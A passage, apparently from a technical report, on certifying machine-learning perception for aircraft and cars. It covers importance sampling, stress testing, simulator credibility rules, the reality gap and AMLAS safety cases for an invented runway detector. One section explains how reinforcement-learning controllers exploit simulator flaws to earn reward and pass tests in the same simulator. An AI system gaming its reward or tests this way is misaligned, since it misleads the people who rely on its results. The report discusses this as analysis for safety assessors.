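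If one haze failure appears, its weight is about 1.25, compared with 0.001 for each of the others, and it raises the estimate to about 15 in 10,000. The method is unbiased, so its estimates are right on average, but most individual tests would give estimates that are far too low. An assessor should therefore check how much of an estimate comes from its heaviest failure. If that share is more than 90%, as it is here, the developer needs many more runs in the condition where that failure occurred.

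If the scheme never samples haze, even the average is wrong. The same applies to any other condition missing from the operational profile.

The 10% margin doesn't reflect this, because the developer calculates it from the failures that did occur. About 720 of the 900 runs were ordinary landings, and the absence of failures among them shows only that the failure rate in ordinary landings is below about one in 240. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 ordinary landings without a failure, as before. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to measure a known weakness, but not the number of random tests needed to rule out an unknown one.

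Moss and colleagues compared search strategies on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, one less likely than the other, giving each strategy 90 runs. The strategy that only traced the edges of failure regions gave an estimate that was off by 94%. The one that concentrated on predicted failures found the most, in 71% of its runs, but its estimate was off by 22%. The one that only explored where the outcome was most uncertain found failures in only 4% of its runs, but its estimate was off by 4%. A combination of all three did slightly better still.

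### Accelerated tests of driving systems

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied importance sampling to traffic. In its simulator, the surrounding cars normally follow probabilities learned from recorded human driving. At critical moments, a neural network raises the chance that the most threatening car will do something dangerous, such as cutting in. If a human driver would cut in once in 10,000 such moments and the simulated car does so once in ten, any crash that follows has a weight of 1/1,000.

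They trained the network by reinforcement learning and rewarded it for making the estimated crash rate more precise. They also removed uneventful moments from the training data, because the network learns nothing from them. Most moments in traffic are uneventful, and removing them cut 99.78% of the time steps in the basic motorway experiment.

The table compares how many tests are needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30% at 90% confidence. Feng and colleagues calculated most of the figures for ordinary traffic instead of running that many tests.

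| Test | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m of two-lane motorway, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 |
| 25 km of three-lane motorway, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,800 |
| Motorway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 |

On the test tracks, a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, reacted to virtual traffic.

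The 400 m experiment also included 234 million tests in ordinary traffic as a check. Crashes were about 20,000 times more frequent in the accelerated traffic, but the weighted crash rate agreed with the rate in ordinary traffic. This is good evidence that the method works, although the ordinary tests contained only about 37 crashes, too few to reveal a small bias. For a much safer car, this check would require too many tests to be practical.

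One variant of the method collected its training data using the same network it was training. The resulting test underestimated the crash rate, even though training had seemed to be working because crashes became much more frequent as it went on.

Long scenarios are another difficulty, because a run's weight is the product of the weights at every step. If a test makes each of 100 steps 10% more likely than in real traffic, the final weight is about 1/14,000. Small differences between runs can then make their weights vary so much that a few runs determine the estimate. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, warn that this can make importance sampling severely inefficient in complex scenarios. Feng and colleagues limit the problem by changing only one car's behaviour, and only at a few critical moments.

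The group's latest paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), adds human error to the simulated traffic. Each simulated driver has a small chance of temporarily overlooking a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjust these chances until the mix of crashes resembles real crash statistics. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records.

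*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this traffic to test a recent version of Autoware over about 3,500 laps of a simulated town. The estimated crash rate was about three per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The test also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a small roundabout, but only when another vehicle was in a particular position. The developers fixed the fault.

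Ordinary simulation could estimate a crash rate that high to within 10% in about 33,000 miles, but it would need about 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. The team also gave Autoware the true positions of other road users instead of camera images, so the result measures its planning but not its perception.

Liu and colleagues also tested 14 driving skills in prepared scenarios, and Autoware failed eight. It hit pedestrians in 79% of the cases where they crossed away from a crosswalk. That is a serious weakness, but the figure doesn't measure how often Autoware would crash on real roads. *TeraSim* (2025), a paper on the simulator used in these tests, explains that prepared scenarios don't occur in the same proportions as events in real traffic.

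### Searching for the likeliest failure

Moss and colleagues separate three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating how often failures happen. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. A reinforcement learning program controls the random events in a simulation, such as gusts or another aircraft's turns. It earns a reward for causing a failure, and a larger one if the events leading to the failure are likely. This steers the search away from combinations of events that would almost never occur.

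The result is a list of plausible failures for engineers to fix, without a failure rate. Suppose the likeliest sequence that makes a landing system fail has a probability of one in ten million. Ten sequences about that likely would together cause one failure in a million landings, while 10,000 would cause one in 1,000. Finding the likeliest sequence doesn't show how many others exist, and a search that finds no failure may have missed some that do.

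*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applies the method to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which makes a series of decisions as two aircraft approach each other. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, by 2023 nobody had extended the method to networks that process single images. The invented developer could still use it on the complete landing system, which follows the runway from one image to the next. The search might find that a brief patch of glare is most dangerous just after a gust shifts the runway in the image.

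### Xwing's runway detector

Moss and colleagues tested a runway detector from Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. Their method, Bayesian safety validation, builds a fast statistical model, called a surrogate, that predicts where the detector will fail. Each round, the method selects three new landing images to simulate: one from where the surrogate's predictions are most uncertain, one from the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one from inside a predicted failure region. The first two selections initially favour conditions common in real use, and the third always does. The method then updates the surrogate with the detector's results.

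A flight simulator generated the images, which varied only in distance to the runway (up to four nautical miles) and approach angle (one to seven degrees). After 333 rounds, the detector had missed the runway in 571 of 999 images. Weighting these failures by how often each distance and angle was assumed to occur gave a failure rate of 0.58%. At that rate, ordinary sampling would have produced only about six failures in 999 images.

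On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's estimates were within 1% of the truth after 999 runs. On one of these problems, ordinary sampling found no failures in about 250,000 runs.

The 0.58% comes from the surrogate's predictions, which the team evaluated on a grid of 500 distances by 500 angles. If the surrogate has missed a failure region, the estimate will omit it too. A grid also becomes impractical with more variables. Durand, then Xwing's head of perception, said in a 2023 talk that samples get further apart as variables are added, so a failure between them can go unnoticed. Moss and colleagues suggest other sampling methods for larger problems, but their runway result covers only two variables.

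The result also depends heavily on the assumed operational profile. *Formal and Practical Elements* reports the same 0.58%, but after 33 rounds and with a different profile. Under that profile, about 3.8% of images come from more than three nautical miles away, compared with about 0.26% under the profile in Moss and colleagues' paper. If most failures happen at long range, the two profiles should give very different rates, so the shared 0.58% is best treated as an illustration.

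The estimate is 58 times Xwing's limit of one missed runway in 10,000 approaches, but the two aren't strictly comparable because each run tested one image and an approach contains many. *Formal and Practical Elements* suggests switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, which would meet the requirement in its example. It also recommends telling developers only the general characteristics of the failures, so that they can't train the network on the test images.

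In 2023, Moss and colleagues reported that Xwing was using the method to supplement its certification work with the FAA. The study counted only missed runways as failures, so the hypothetical developer would have to count wrong positions as well.

### A precedent from collision avoidance

Aviation authorities already judge one system largely by simulating rare, dangerous situations. The system, carried on large aircraft, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) explain in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that the established version, TCAS, follows hand-written logic that is hard to modify. For its successor, ACAS X, a computer works out the best advice for each situation by optimising against a model of how aircraft move. Although ACAS X is not a neural network trained on images, its logic is similarly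 difficult to check rule by rule.

Most of a flight passes with no other aircraft nearby, so simulating whole flights would waste nearly all the effort. Testers instead simulate only encounters, which they draw from statistical models fitted to radar data. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes a standard American set of encounters from a model built on nine months of radar data.

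Lincoln Laboratory (2018), a US research centre, reports using 500,000 simulated encounters to test version 7.1 of TCAS. For ACAS X, the *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* used encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, ten times what a failure-free test of the one-in-a-billion limit would need. The European study's purpose, however, was to compare ACAS X with TCAS.

The main measure is the risk ratio:

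risk ratio = chance of a near mid-air collision with the system / chance without it

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Fewer than a tenth of these would be actual collisions. If a set of encounters produced 1,000 near mid-air collisions without a collision avoidance system and 50 with one, the system's risk ratio would be 0.05. Testers also count unnecessary alerts, because a system that constantly warned pilots might achieve a good ratio but lose their trust.

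A risk ratio can hide harm that the system itself causes. Those 50 near-collisions might include ten that happened only because the system directed a pilot to climb into the other aircraft's path. Testers can find such cases by running each encounter with and without the system.

According to *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (2008), the FAA's safety studies draw on flight tests and demonstrations as well as simulation. A hundred staged encounters would give only a rough risk ratio, and crews couldn't safely fly the most dangerous ones. Flight tests are more useful for checking the simulation's inputs, such as the noise in position measurements and the time pilots take to respond. Blom, Hernandez Medel and colleagues argue that existing validation methods account for uncertainty in these inputs only to a limited extent.

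The invented developer can copy the approach but has only 10,000 recorded landings, while the European encounter model draws on more than 12 million flight hours of radar data. A collision-avoidance simulator can also represent each aircraft as a moving point, whereas a runway detector needs realistic images.

### What a simulator hour is worth

The condition in which the hypothetical detector often fails occurs about once in 500 hours of ordinary simulation. One hour devoted to that condition contains ten such landings, as many as 5,000 ordinary hours, and the detector would fail in about five of the ten. A log of simulator time would still record this as a single hour, so requiring a minimum number of failure-free hours would favour developers who simulated easy landings.

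Requiring hours of difficult landings wouldn't solve the problem, because the result would depend on how difficult the developer made them. Xwing's detector failed in 57% of the chosen images, but its estimated failure rate in use was 0.58%.

An authority could instead ask for the weighted failure rate and the sampling plan used to calculate it, and require enough ordinary landings to limit the risk from unknown weaknesses. For the hypothetical detector, 900 aimed landings and 30,000 ordinary ones would take about 3,100 hours, compared with 100,000 hours for plain simulation. Even if the ordinary landings produced no dangerous errors, unknown weaknesses could still cause up to one in every 10,000 landings, so the developer would have to make the known weakness much rarer or run a longer test.

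## Checking that the simulator can be believed

A detector's failure rate in simulated landings applies to the real aircraft only if the simulator is close enough to reality. Engineers call the difference between simulator and reality the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this gap and describes two ways it can mislead a tester. A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, because a system can pass there and fail on the road. A simulator can also raise false alarms, which lead engineers to spend time on faults that exist only in the simulation.

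### Where simulators go wrong

For a camera-based detector, the main risk is that rendered images can look realistic to a pilot but still differ from a real camera's output. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to reproduce. A simulator may therefore be good enough to test how a car plans its path but not how it interprets camera images.

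The physics can also be wrong. If a simulated aircraft pitches too little in gusts, the runway stays too steady in the image, and the detector's task is easier than it would be in flight.

People are harder to simulate than aircraft. Many driving tests replay recorded traffic, so the other cars don't react to the tested car. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video. In a closed-loop simulation the other cars do react, but this requires a model of how people react. This matters less for a runway detector, although a pilot's corrections on the approach are also human behaviour.

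Finally, even a simulator that renders every landing perfectly will give the wrong failure rate if it draws the wrong mix of landings.

### Failures that did not carry over

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) measured how well simulated failures predict real ones. They drove a small car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulator built to match. They tested a neural network that steered from camera images and a system that found obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives while software adds virtual obstacles to its real sensor data.

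| System and course | Failures in reality | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

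The simulator agreed with reality only when neither produced a failure. It produced five failures that did not occur in reality and missed all seven that did. Mixed-reality testing produced the same number of failures as reality every time.

The team traced the depth-sensor failures to perception. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs on the hard course, both in reality and in simulation. Errors in the simulated physics also made the car turn too tightly, by about 45% on left turns and about 14% on right turns, perhaps because someone had calibrated the simulator on right turns.

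The tests used a toy car indoors, and there were few runs. If four failures were scattered at random over the 16 real and simulated depth-sensor runs, they would all fall in real runs or all in simulated runs about one time in 13. The result for the camera on the hard course is much harder to explain by chance. The results are a poor guide to how large the gap is for a full-size car with a better simulator, but they show that a simulator can be wrong in both directions at once.

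About three-quarters of the studies in the 2026 review propose ways to reduce the gap, but only 61 of the 235 measured more than one of the things that matter, such as the sensor data, the driving behaviour and the safety outcome. For most proposed improvements, it is still unclear whether more realistic images make test results more accurate.

### What 300 matching landings show

The developer of the invented runway detector has repeated 300 real landings in the simulator. Suppose the detector never makes a dangerous error in one version of a landing but not in the other. By the zero-failure rule, the developer can be 95% confident that such a mismatch occurs in at most 3/300, or 1%, of landings. The target is one dangerous error in 10,000 landings, so this limit is 100 times too loose.

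More simulation doesn't help. Any dangerous error in reality either also occurs in the simulated version of the landing or it doesn't, so

real error rate ≤ simulated error rate + rate of real errors that the simulator misses

If the detector completes 30,000 simulated landings without a dangerous error, its error rate in simulation is at most 0.01%. Errors that the simulator misses could add as much as 1 percentage point, bringing the limit to 1.01%. After three million simulated landings without a dangerous error, the limit would still be just over 1%. The comparison of landings doesn't support any claim of a lower rate, which would have to rely on the simulator's model of cameras, light and aircraft.

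The comparison adds even less than this suggests. If none of the 300 real landings contained a dangerous error, they support a 1% limit on the rate of such errors without any simulator. Lowering the limit on disagreement to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 matching pairs. Each pair includes a real landing, and 30,000 real landings without a dangerous error would be enough to approve the detector directly.

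Agreement on successes is also weak evidence that the simulator is realistic. A detector that just meets its target has only about a 3% chance of making any dangerous error in 300 landings, so the developer will probably see 300 successes in both the real and the simulated landings. A simulator that showed every runway in perfect light would pass that comparison too.

### What the road-vehicle rules require

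The European regulation on fully automated vehicles (EUR-Lex) requires manufacturers to show that their simulators can be trusted, through a process it calls credibility assessment. The manufacturer must compile a "simulation handbook" that sets out the simulation's scope, including its purpose, its assumptions and the limits of its validity. The manufacturer must also justify how far the simulation may differ from reality for the purpose of the test.

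The error analysis starts with the simulator's code and numerical errors, such as rounding. The manufacturer then varies the inputs to find which ones affect the results most, and works out how uncertain the results are overall. If they are too uncertain, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. For example, if the simulator could understate the invented detector's position error by two metres, the developer could lower the threshold for a dangerous error from ten metres to eight.

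To compare the simulator with physical tests, the manufacturer chooses measures such as the detection rate, sets a threshold for each and shows that the simulator meets every threshold. The scenarios should cover as much of the operational design domain as possible. The authority reviews the documents and may run physical tests of its own.

The manufacturer also has to keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence for certification, and be able to trace each result to its version. If the invented developer improved the glare model halfway through 30,000 landings, it would have to identify in the handbook which landings used the old model, and show that the comparison with real landings still holds for the new one.

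Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, explains why the regulation requires all this and not just a comparison with real data. Real data cover only a limited range of conditions, and simulators vary too much for a general pass mark to make sense. The assessment therefore also covers the team's expertise and how well it manages the simulator. Expertise and good management make mistakes less likely, but an expert team with excellent records can still model glare poorly.

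Under the guidance, the manufacturer should also state how far its use of the simulator goes beyond the conditions in which the simulator has been compared with reality. If the invented developer's 300 landings all had visibility of at least ten kilometres, simulated landings in five kilometres are an extrapolation. The comparison should also use different scenarios from those used to tune the simulator, since a simulator tuned to match the 300 landings would match them even if it were inaccurate for others.

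Running a real test only once doesn't show how much the result would vary between runs. When a simulated landing differs slightly from the real one, the invented developer can't tell whether the simulator is wrong or whether two real landings would have differed by as much. Flying a few approaches several times in similar conditions would help to distinguish simulator error from normal variation.

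The UN rules that WP.29 adopted in June 2026 follow the same approach. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* says the draft requires estimates of numerical error and an explanation of any discrepancy between simulated and real results, but doesn't set a level of realism. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators and so has an interest in demanding rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a proposal, made two weeks before the vote, that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

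Regulators have not settled how much margin is enough. France reported on a May 2026 workshop about extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules, and uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels were among the points that still needed agreement (GlobalAutoRegs, *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, 2026).

An authority can accept a simulator for some purposes and not others. The JRC's guidance includes a scale on which simulation may be given no credit, used to help choose the physical tests, or allowed to replace some or all of them. The invented developer's 300 pairs could reasonably support using the simulator to choose the real landings most worth flying, but they are far from enough to support replacing all real landings with simulation.

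### Ways to narrow the gap

The easiest improvement is to recreate more of the existing recordings in the simulator. The invented developer has 10,000 recorded landings but has recreated only 300 of them. Recreating the 2,000 held-out landings without a disagreement would lower the limit from one in 100 to about one in 670. Landings the detector was trained on are less useful for this check.

Pairs are most useful in the conditions where the simulator is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the error analysis shows that glare and haze strongly affect the detector's output while cloud shape does not. If glare and haze together affect 1% of landings, 300 matching pairs in those conditions limit the disagreement caused by glare and haze to 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000 landings. This limit is 100 times lower than 300 pairs drawn at random would give. It assumes that the simulator can be trusted in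 the other 99% of landings, where it could have a weakness nobody has thought of.

Comparing internal quantities provides more information from each pair. In the indoor experiment, the camera system completed the easy course every time in simulation and in reality, but the simulated path differed from the real one by up to about half a metre. A pass-or-fail comparison would have missed this. The invented developer could compare where the detector places each corner of the runway, how confident it is and how these change during the approach. A systematic shift of one metre would show up clearly in 300 pairs, long before any landing became dangerous.

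These measurements still can't cover the rarest cases without an assumption about how the differences between real and simulated position errors are distributed. If the differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre, a difference of ten metres will practically never happen. But the simulator might badly render a condition that occurs once in 2,000 landings. A random sample of 300 pairs has an 86% chance of missing that condition, and the condition could cause up to five times as many dangerous errors as the target allows.

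Physical understanding is the best support for going beyond the data. In uniform haze, the contrast of a distant object falls exponentially with distance:

contrast at distance d = contrast up close × e^(−kd)

Once engineers have measured k, which depends on the thickness of the haze, they can predict the contrast at distances nobody has recorded. They can also test parts of the simulator separately, for instance by shining a lamp into the real camera in a laboratory thousands of times. London says rFpro checked its fog and lighting against theory, and its camera model against both theory and experiment. Agreement with theory shows that the code implements the equations correctly, but an experiment is needed to show that the equations describe the camera.

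Developers can use physics to predict the light that reaches the sensor, but not how a network will respond to any small errors left in the simulated image, so they still have to run the detector on real images.

Mixed reality avoids part of the problem by keeping the real images. The invented developer could draw a vehicle onto the runway in a recorded approach, which would preserve the real glare and sensor noise. This method works better for adding objects than for changing the weather, which affects the whole image.

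### Mobileye's objection

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, argued in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that validating a simulator can be as hard as validating the driver, because a simulator that is accurate for one driving system may not be accurate for another. Suppose a simulator predicts one system's accident probability to within one in a billion. The developer then changes the system, and the new version has a one in 100 million chance of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. If the simulator doesn't model that confusion, it will miss a risk ten times larger than its supposed margin of error.

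The hypothetical developer faces the same difficulty with each new version of the detector. The 300 pairs compare how one network responds to the simulator and to reality. A retrained network might rely on asphalt texture, which the old network ignored and the simulator renders badly.

The argument is a sound warning against trusting a simulator because of its past record. Agreement isn't guaranteed to carry over, but it may. If engineers understand what changed and which parts of the simulator the change depends on, they can recheck only those parts.

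The argument for using a simulator is also weaker for perception than for driving. People react to what a car does, so recorded traffic soon becomes unrealistic if the tested car behaves differently from the one in the recording. A runway doesn't react to the detector, so the developer can test every new version on real recordings without a simulator, at least until the detector's output would have changed the flight path.

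A simulator can be useful without being accurate to one in a billion. If a developer uses it to find possible failures and then checks them with a real aircraft or real images, a false alarm only wastes some time. Accuracy matters far more when the developer wants to count clean simulated landings as proof of safety. Mobileye addressed this problem by relying less on statistics for planning and using formal rules, such as minimum following distances, that engineers can check mathematically.

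### A simulator that replaced animal trials

In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal trials in testing an artificial pancreas, a system that reads a patient's glucose sensor and controls an insulin pump. The universities of Virginia and Padova developed the simulator, which became known as UVA/Padova. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes its 300 virtual patients, divided equally between adults, adolescents and children, and its models of the errors real glucose sensors make and of how real pumps deliver insulin.

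Its success owed a lot to how well the problem suited simulation. The software under test receives one main number, the glucose level, every few minutes. Physiologists had studied for decades how the body absorbs and uses glucose, and could describe the process with a modest set of equations. Researchers had also given more than 200 healthy volunteers meals and infusions containing chemical tracers, which let them measure separately how glucose entered the blood and how the body removed it. These measurements made it much less likely that a model would get both processes wrong but still produce the right glucose level because the errors cancelled out.

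The virtual patients also varied as real patients do. A controller had to work both for patients who respond strongly to insulin and for those who barely respond, a range that a small animal study could not have covered.

The simulator also had a modest job. It replaced tests on animals, which are themselves an imperfect model of people, and trials on closely supervised human patients came next. Nobody needed it to show that a dangerous error happens less than once in 10,000 uses. It also had flaws, and a later version, which the FDA accepted in 2013, better represented low blood sugar, the most immediate danger of too much insulin.

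A camera image contains millions of numbers, and no short set of equations describes everything that can appear around a runway. ACAS X is closer to the diabetes case because each aircraft can be treated as a moving point. The hypothetical developer could still follow the diabetes example by measuring the intermediate steps, from the light at the lens to the corners the detector finds, and by asking for limited credit first.

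### Simulators that are themselves learned

Engineers wrote the diabetes model by hand, but some newer simulators are neural networks trained on recordings of the world. In February 2026, Waymo introduced its World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. The World Model produces matching camera and laser-sensor data, and engineers can use written descriptions to request events that Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado.

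A learned simulator can reproduce subtle features of real images that nobody would think to program, so it may well narrow the gap between simulation and reality in ordinary conditions. It is harder to trust in unusual conditions because it produces whatever its training makes likely, whereas a hand-written model of haze, for example, follows a physical law even at densities nobody has recorded. A generated tornado can look realistic and still throw debris, bend trees or blur a laser sensor in ways that no real tornado would.

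Parts of the European credibility assessment fit these simulators poorly. The regulation suggests comparing the code with exact solutions where that applies, but there is no exact solution for what a street should look like. More of the case therefore has to rest on comparison with reality, for which there are the fewest data. Version control also becomes more important, because retraining can change every scene the simulator generates. The regulation also requires manufacturers to be able to rerun a random simulation exactly, so the developer would have to save each scene's random numbers and the network version.

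A learned simulator may also have the same gaps as the system it tests. If the invented developer trained the detector and the simulator on the same 10,000 landings, and none of them was at an airport surrounded by red soil, the detector might fail at such an airport and the simulator would be unlikely to generate one unless prompted. When prompted for a rare event, the simulator shows what it might look like but gives no reliable estimate of how often it happens.

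A developer can check a learned simulator by holding back some real landings from its training. The simulator is given the first few seconds of each landing and generates the rest, and the developer runs the detector on the real and generated versions. This is a paired comparison, so 300 clean pairs would again support a limit of only 1%.

### Training and testing in the same simulator

A reinforcement learning system repeats whatever earns a reward, so it is very good at exploiting errors in its simulator. Suppose a simulator overstates how much air cushions a hard touchdown. A landing controller trained there may learn to descend too fast, because doing so loses no reward. If the developer then tests the controller in the same simulator, it could complete 30,000 landings without an anomaly. More simulated landings would raise confidence in the controller even though it would damage real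 aircraft.

*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) proposes that applicants show that the simulated environment reacts as the real one does and that the simulated aircraft is similar enough to the real one. These requirements are sensible, but reinforcement learning makes them harder to meet. A tester checks the simulator in a limited number of places, and training may try millions of actions and settle on one that nobody checked.

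Networks trained on synthetic images have a milder version of the problem. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, trained an earlier version of their airport-sign detector on images from a flight simulator. They shuffled 500 images from four airports and kept 30% for testing, so the training and test images shared the simulator's quirks. They also found errors in the positions their software had recorded for the signs, so a simulator's labels need checking too.

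The test set also included about 50 real images from cockpit videos. Average precision on the whole set was above 99%, but most of the images were synthetic, and the paper gives no separate figure for the real ones. Even a perfect score on 50 independent real images would only support a claim that the error rate is below about 6%.

Waymo trains its driving system partly by reinforcement learning in simulation and uses a separate AI "critic" to look for bad driving. Without one, Waymo writes, the driver "risks 'grading its own homework.'" A separate critic is an improvement if the driving system has learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring. It gives less protection against a flaw in the simulated world. If a simulated lorry brakes more gently than a real one would, the critic may not flag the tested car's response. Waymo's critic also reviews real driving, where such a mistake would be more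 likely to show up.

Developers can make simulator flaws harder to exploit by varying the physics and images during training, so that a system can't rely on one exact value. They can also test the system in a second simulator that a different team built from different data. If the invented detector passes in one and fails in the other, at least one simulator is wrong, and the landings on which they disagree are good candidates for real test flights. If it passes in both, that is encouraging, but the simulators may share an error. To check for this, the developer should keep some real landings away from everyone who trains the detector or tunes either simulator, and use them only for the final comparison.

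## Combining the evidence and renewing it after changes

The developer of the hypothetical runway detector has 10,000 recorded landings, a coverage score for them, 30,000 clean simulated landings and 300 real landings that match their simulated repeats. The developer still has to state what each supports and work out what failure rate they support together.

### AMLAS, a method with six stages

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building this kind of safety case. The developer writes down a claim and the evidence for it at each of six stages. The method is mainly for components trained once on labelled data, like the runway detector.

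| Stage | Claim | Evidence for the invented detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements the system places on it | Limit of one dangerous error in 10,000 landings, supported by all later stages |
| 2. Requirements | The model's requirements express what the system needs | Expert review of what counts as a dangerous error |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model | Volume, coverage and label checks |
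| 4. Learning | The developer chose and trained the model appropriately | Learning curve and a log of the versions tried |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data its developers have not seen | Held-out landings, tested by a separate team |
| 6. Deployment | The component meets its requirements inside the aircraft and keeps meeting them | Simulated landings, the 300 pairs and the runtime monitor |

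Volume and diversity both enter at the third stage. Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements, and that the data only have to make it possible to develop one that does. They group the requirements for data under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. They give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, which doctors would use for both men and women although 93.6% of its training data came from men. More data from the same source would probably have had the same imbalance.

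In the fifth stage, people other than the developers collect data meant to break the model, such as images that combine fog, ice and oncoming traffic. The developers must not see these data, because if they did, they could fix the particular failures without fixing the general weakness. To get a failure rate from such a difficult test set, the developers have to weight the results by the operational profile.

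At the sixth stage, clean simulated landings count only alongside a separate claim that the simulator represents the real system closely enough.

AMLAS provides a structure for the argument but doesn't specify how much evidence is required. If the data fall short of a requirement, the developer has to record and justify the gap, but AMLAS has no method for calculating how much the gap adds to the failure rate.

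NASA's *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written to inform the FAA, also doesn't specify amounts. It sorts the evidence into six groups: operating context, requirements, data, performance, architecture and verification. Volume and diversity belong under data, and simulator hours mostly under verification. An authority that looked only at these three measures would learn little about the other groups, such as whether the requirements are right or what happens when the network fails. Agogino and colleagues treat coverage as only partial support for completeness. Like EASA, they want the developer to repeat the performance tests on the version that will run in the aircraft.

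### Adding up the invented results

A dangerous error in service happens either in a condition that the recordings lack or in a familiar one. An error in a familiar condition either also appears in the simulator or doesn't. The developer can therefore add three figures from the earlier calculations:

| Source of dangerous errors | Errors per 10,000 landings | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions, as simulated | At most 1 | 30,000 clean simulated landings |
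| Conditions absent from the recordings | About 2 | 0.4% of landings, with an assumed 5% error rate |
| Errors the simulator misses | At most 100 | 300 matching pairs |
| Total | About 103 | |

The target is one. The detector may be far better than this total suggests, but the evidence can't rule out a failure rate of about one in 100 landings.

The largest figure makes up most of the total. Running 100 times as many clean simulated landings would take 300,000 simulator hours and lower the total from 103 to 102. Recreating another 300 recorded landings would take 30 hours and, if they all matched, lower the total to 53.

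The developer can get a lower limit on the failure rate without the simulator. If the detector makes no dangerous error on 2,000 held-out real landings, the limit is about 15 errors per 10,000, or 17 with the allowance for new conditions. The safety case should therefore base its failure rate on those landings and use the simulator mainly to look for faults. But the allowance for new conditions is by itself twice the target, so the developer would still have to make the detector better at handling such conditions, restrict where it operates or add a monitor good enough to justify a looser target.

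The total is also less certain than its parts. Each of the two limits holds with 95% confidence, so the developer can be only 90% confident that both hold. To be 95% confident in both, the developer would have to raise the limits to about 1.2 and 123. The figure for new conditions is an estimate and could plausibly be about four, if new conditions make up 0.55% of landings and the detector fails in 7% of them.

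Dividing the allowance equally among the three sources would give each a third of an error per 10,000 landings. The developer would then need 90,000 clean simulated landings and 90,000 matching pairs, which would require three times as many real landings as a direct test.

### Evidence that shares the same gaps

A large training set, a clean held-out test and a clean simulation confirm one another less when all three depend on the same recordings. Suppose each has a 10% chance of missing some serious weakness. If they were independent, the chance that all three missed it would be one in 1,000. But if there is an 8% chance that the shared recordings lack the relevant condition, the chance that all three miss the weakness is about 8%.

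The three kinds of evidence often depend on the same recordings. The developer in the example trains the detector on some of the 10,000 landings, tests it on others and tunes the simulator to match them. If every recorded airport is surrounded by grass, the detector could fail where the ground is sand, and none of the results would show it. The estimate of missing conditions could be wrong for the same reason.

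A few hundred landings at new airports, recorded by another team, could therefore be worth more than thousands of extra landings at the old ones. Hawkins and colleagues say that the degree of independence should match how critical the component is, and that it may extend to separate teams or organisations. Agogino and colleagues suggest automated searches for failures as a partial remedy, because these searches don't rely on the developer's ideas about where to look. But a search inside the simulator can't find conditions outside what the simulator can produce.

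### Joining test results with evidence from operation

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) propose a sum similar to the one for the runway detector. Their example is a network that recognises stop signs on German roads and is allowed to miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. To meet this target with 99.99% confidence from testing alone, the network would have to miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images.

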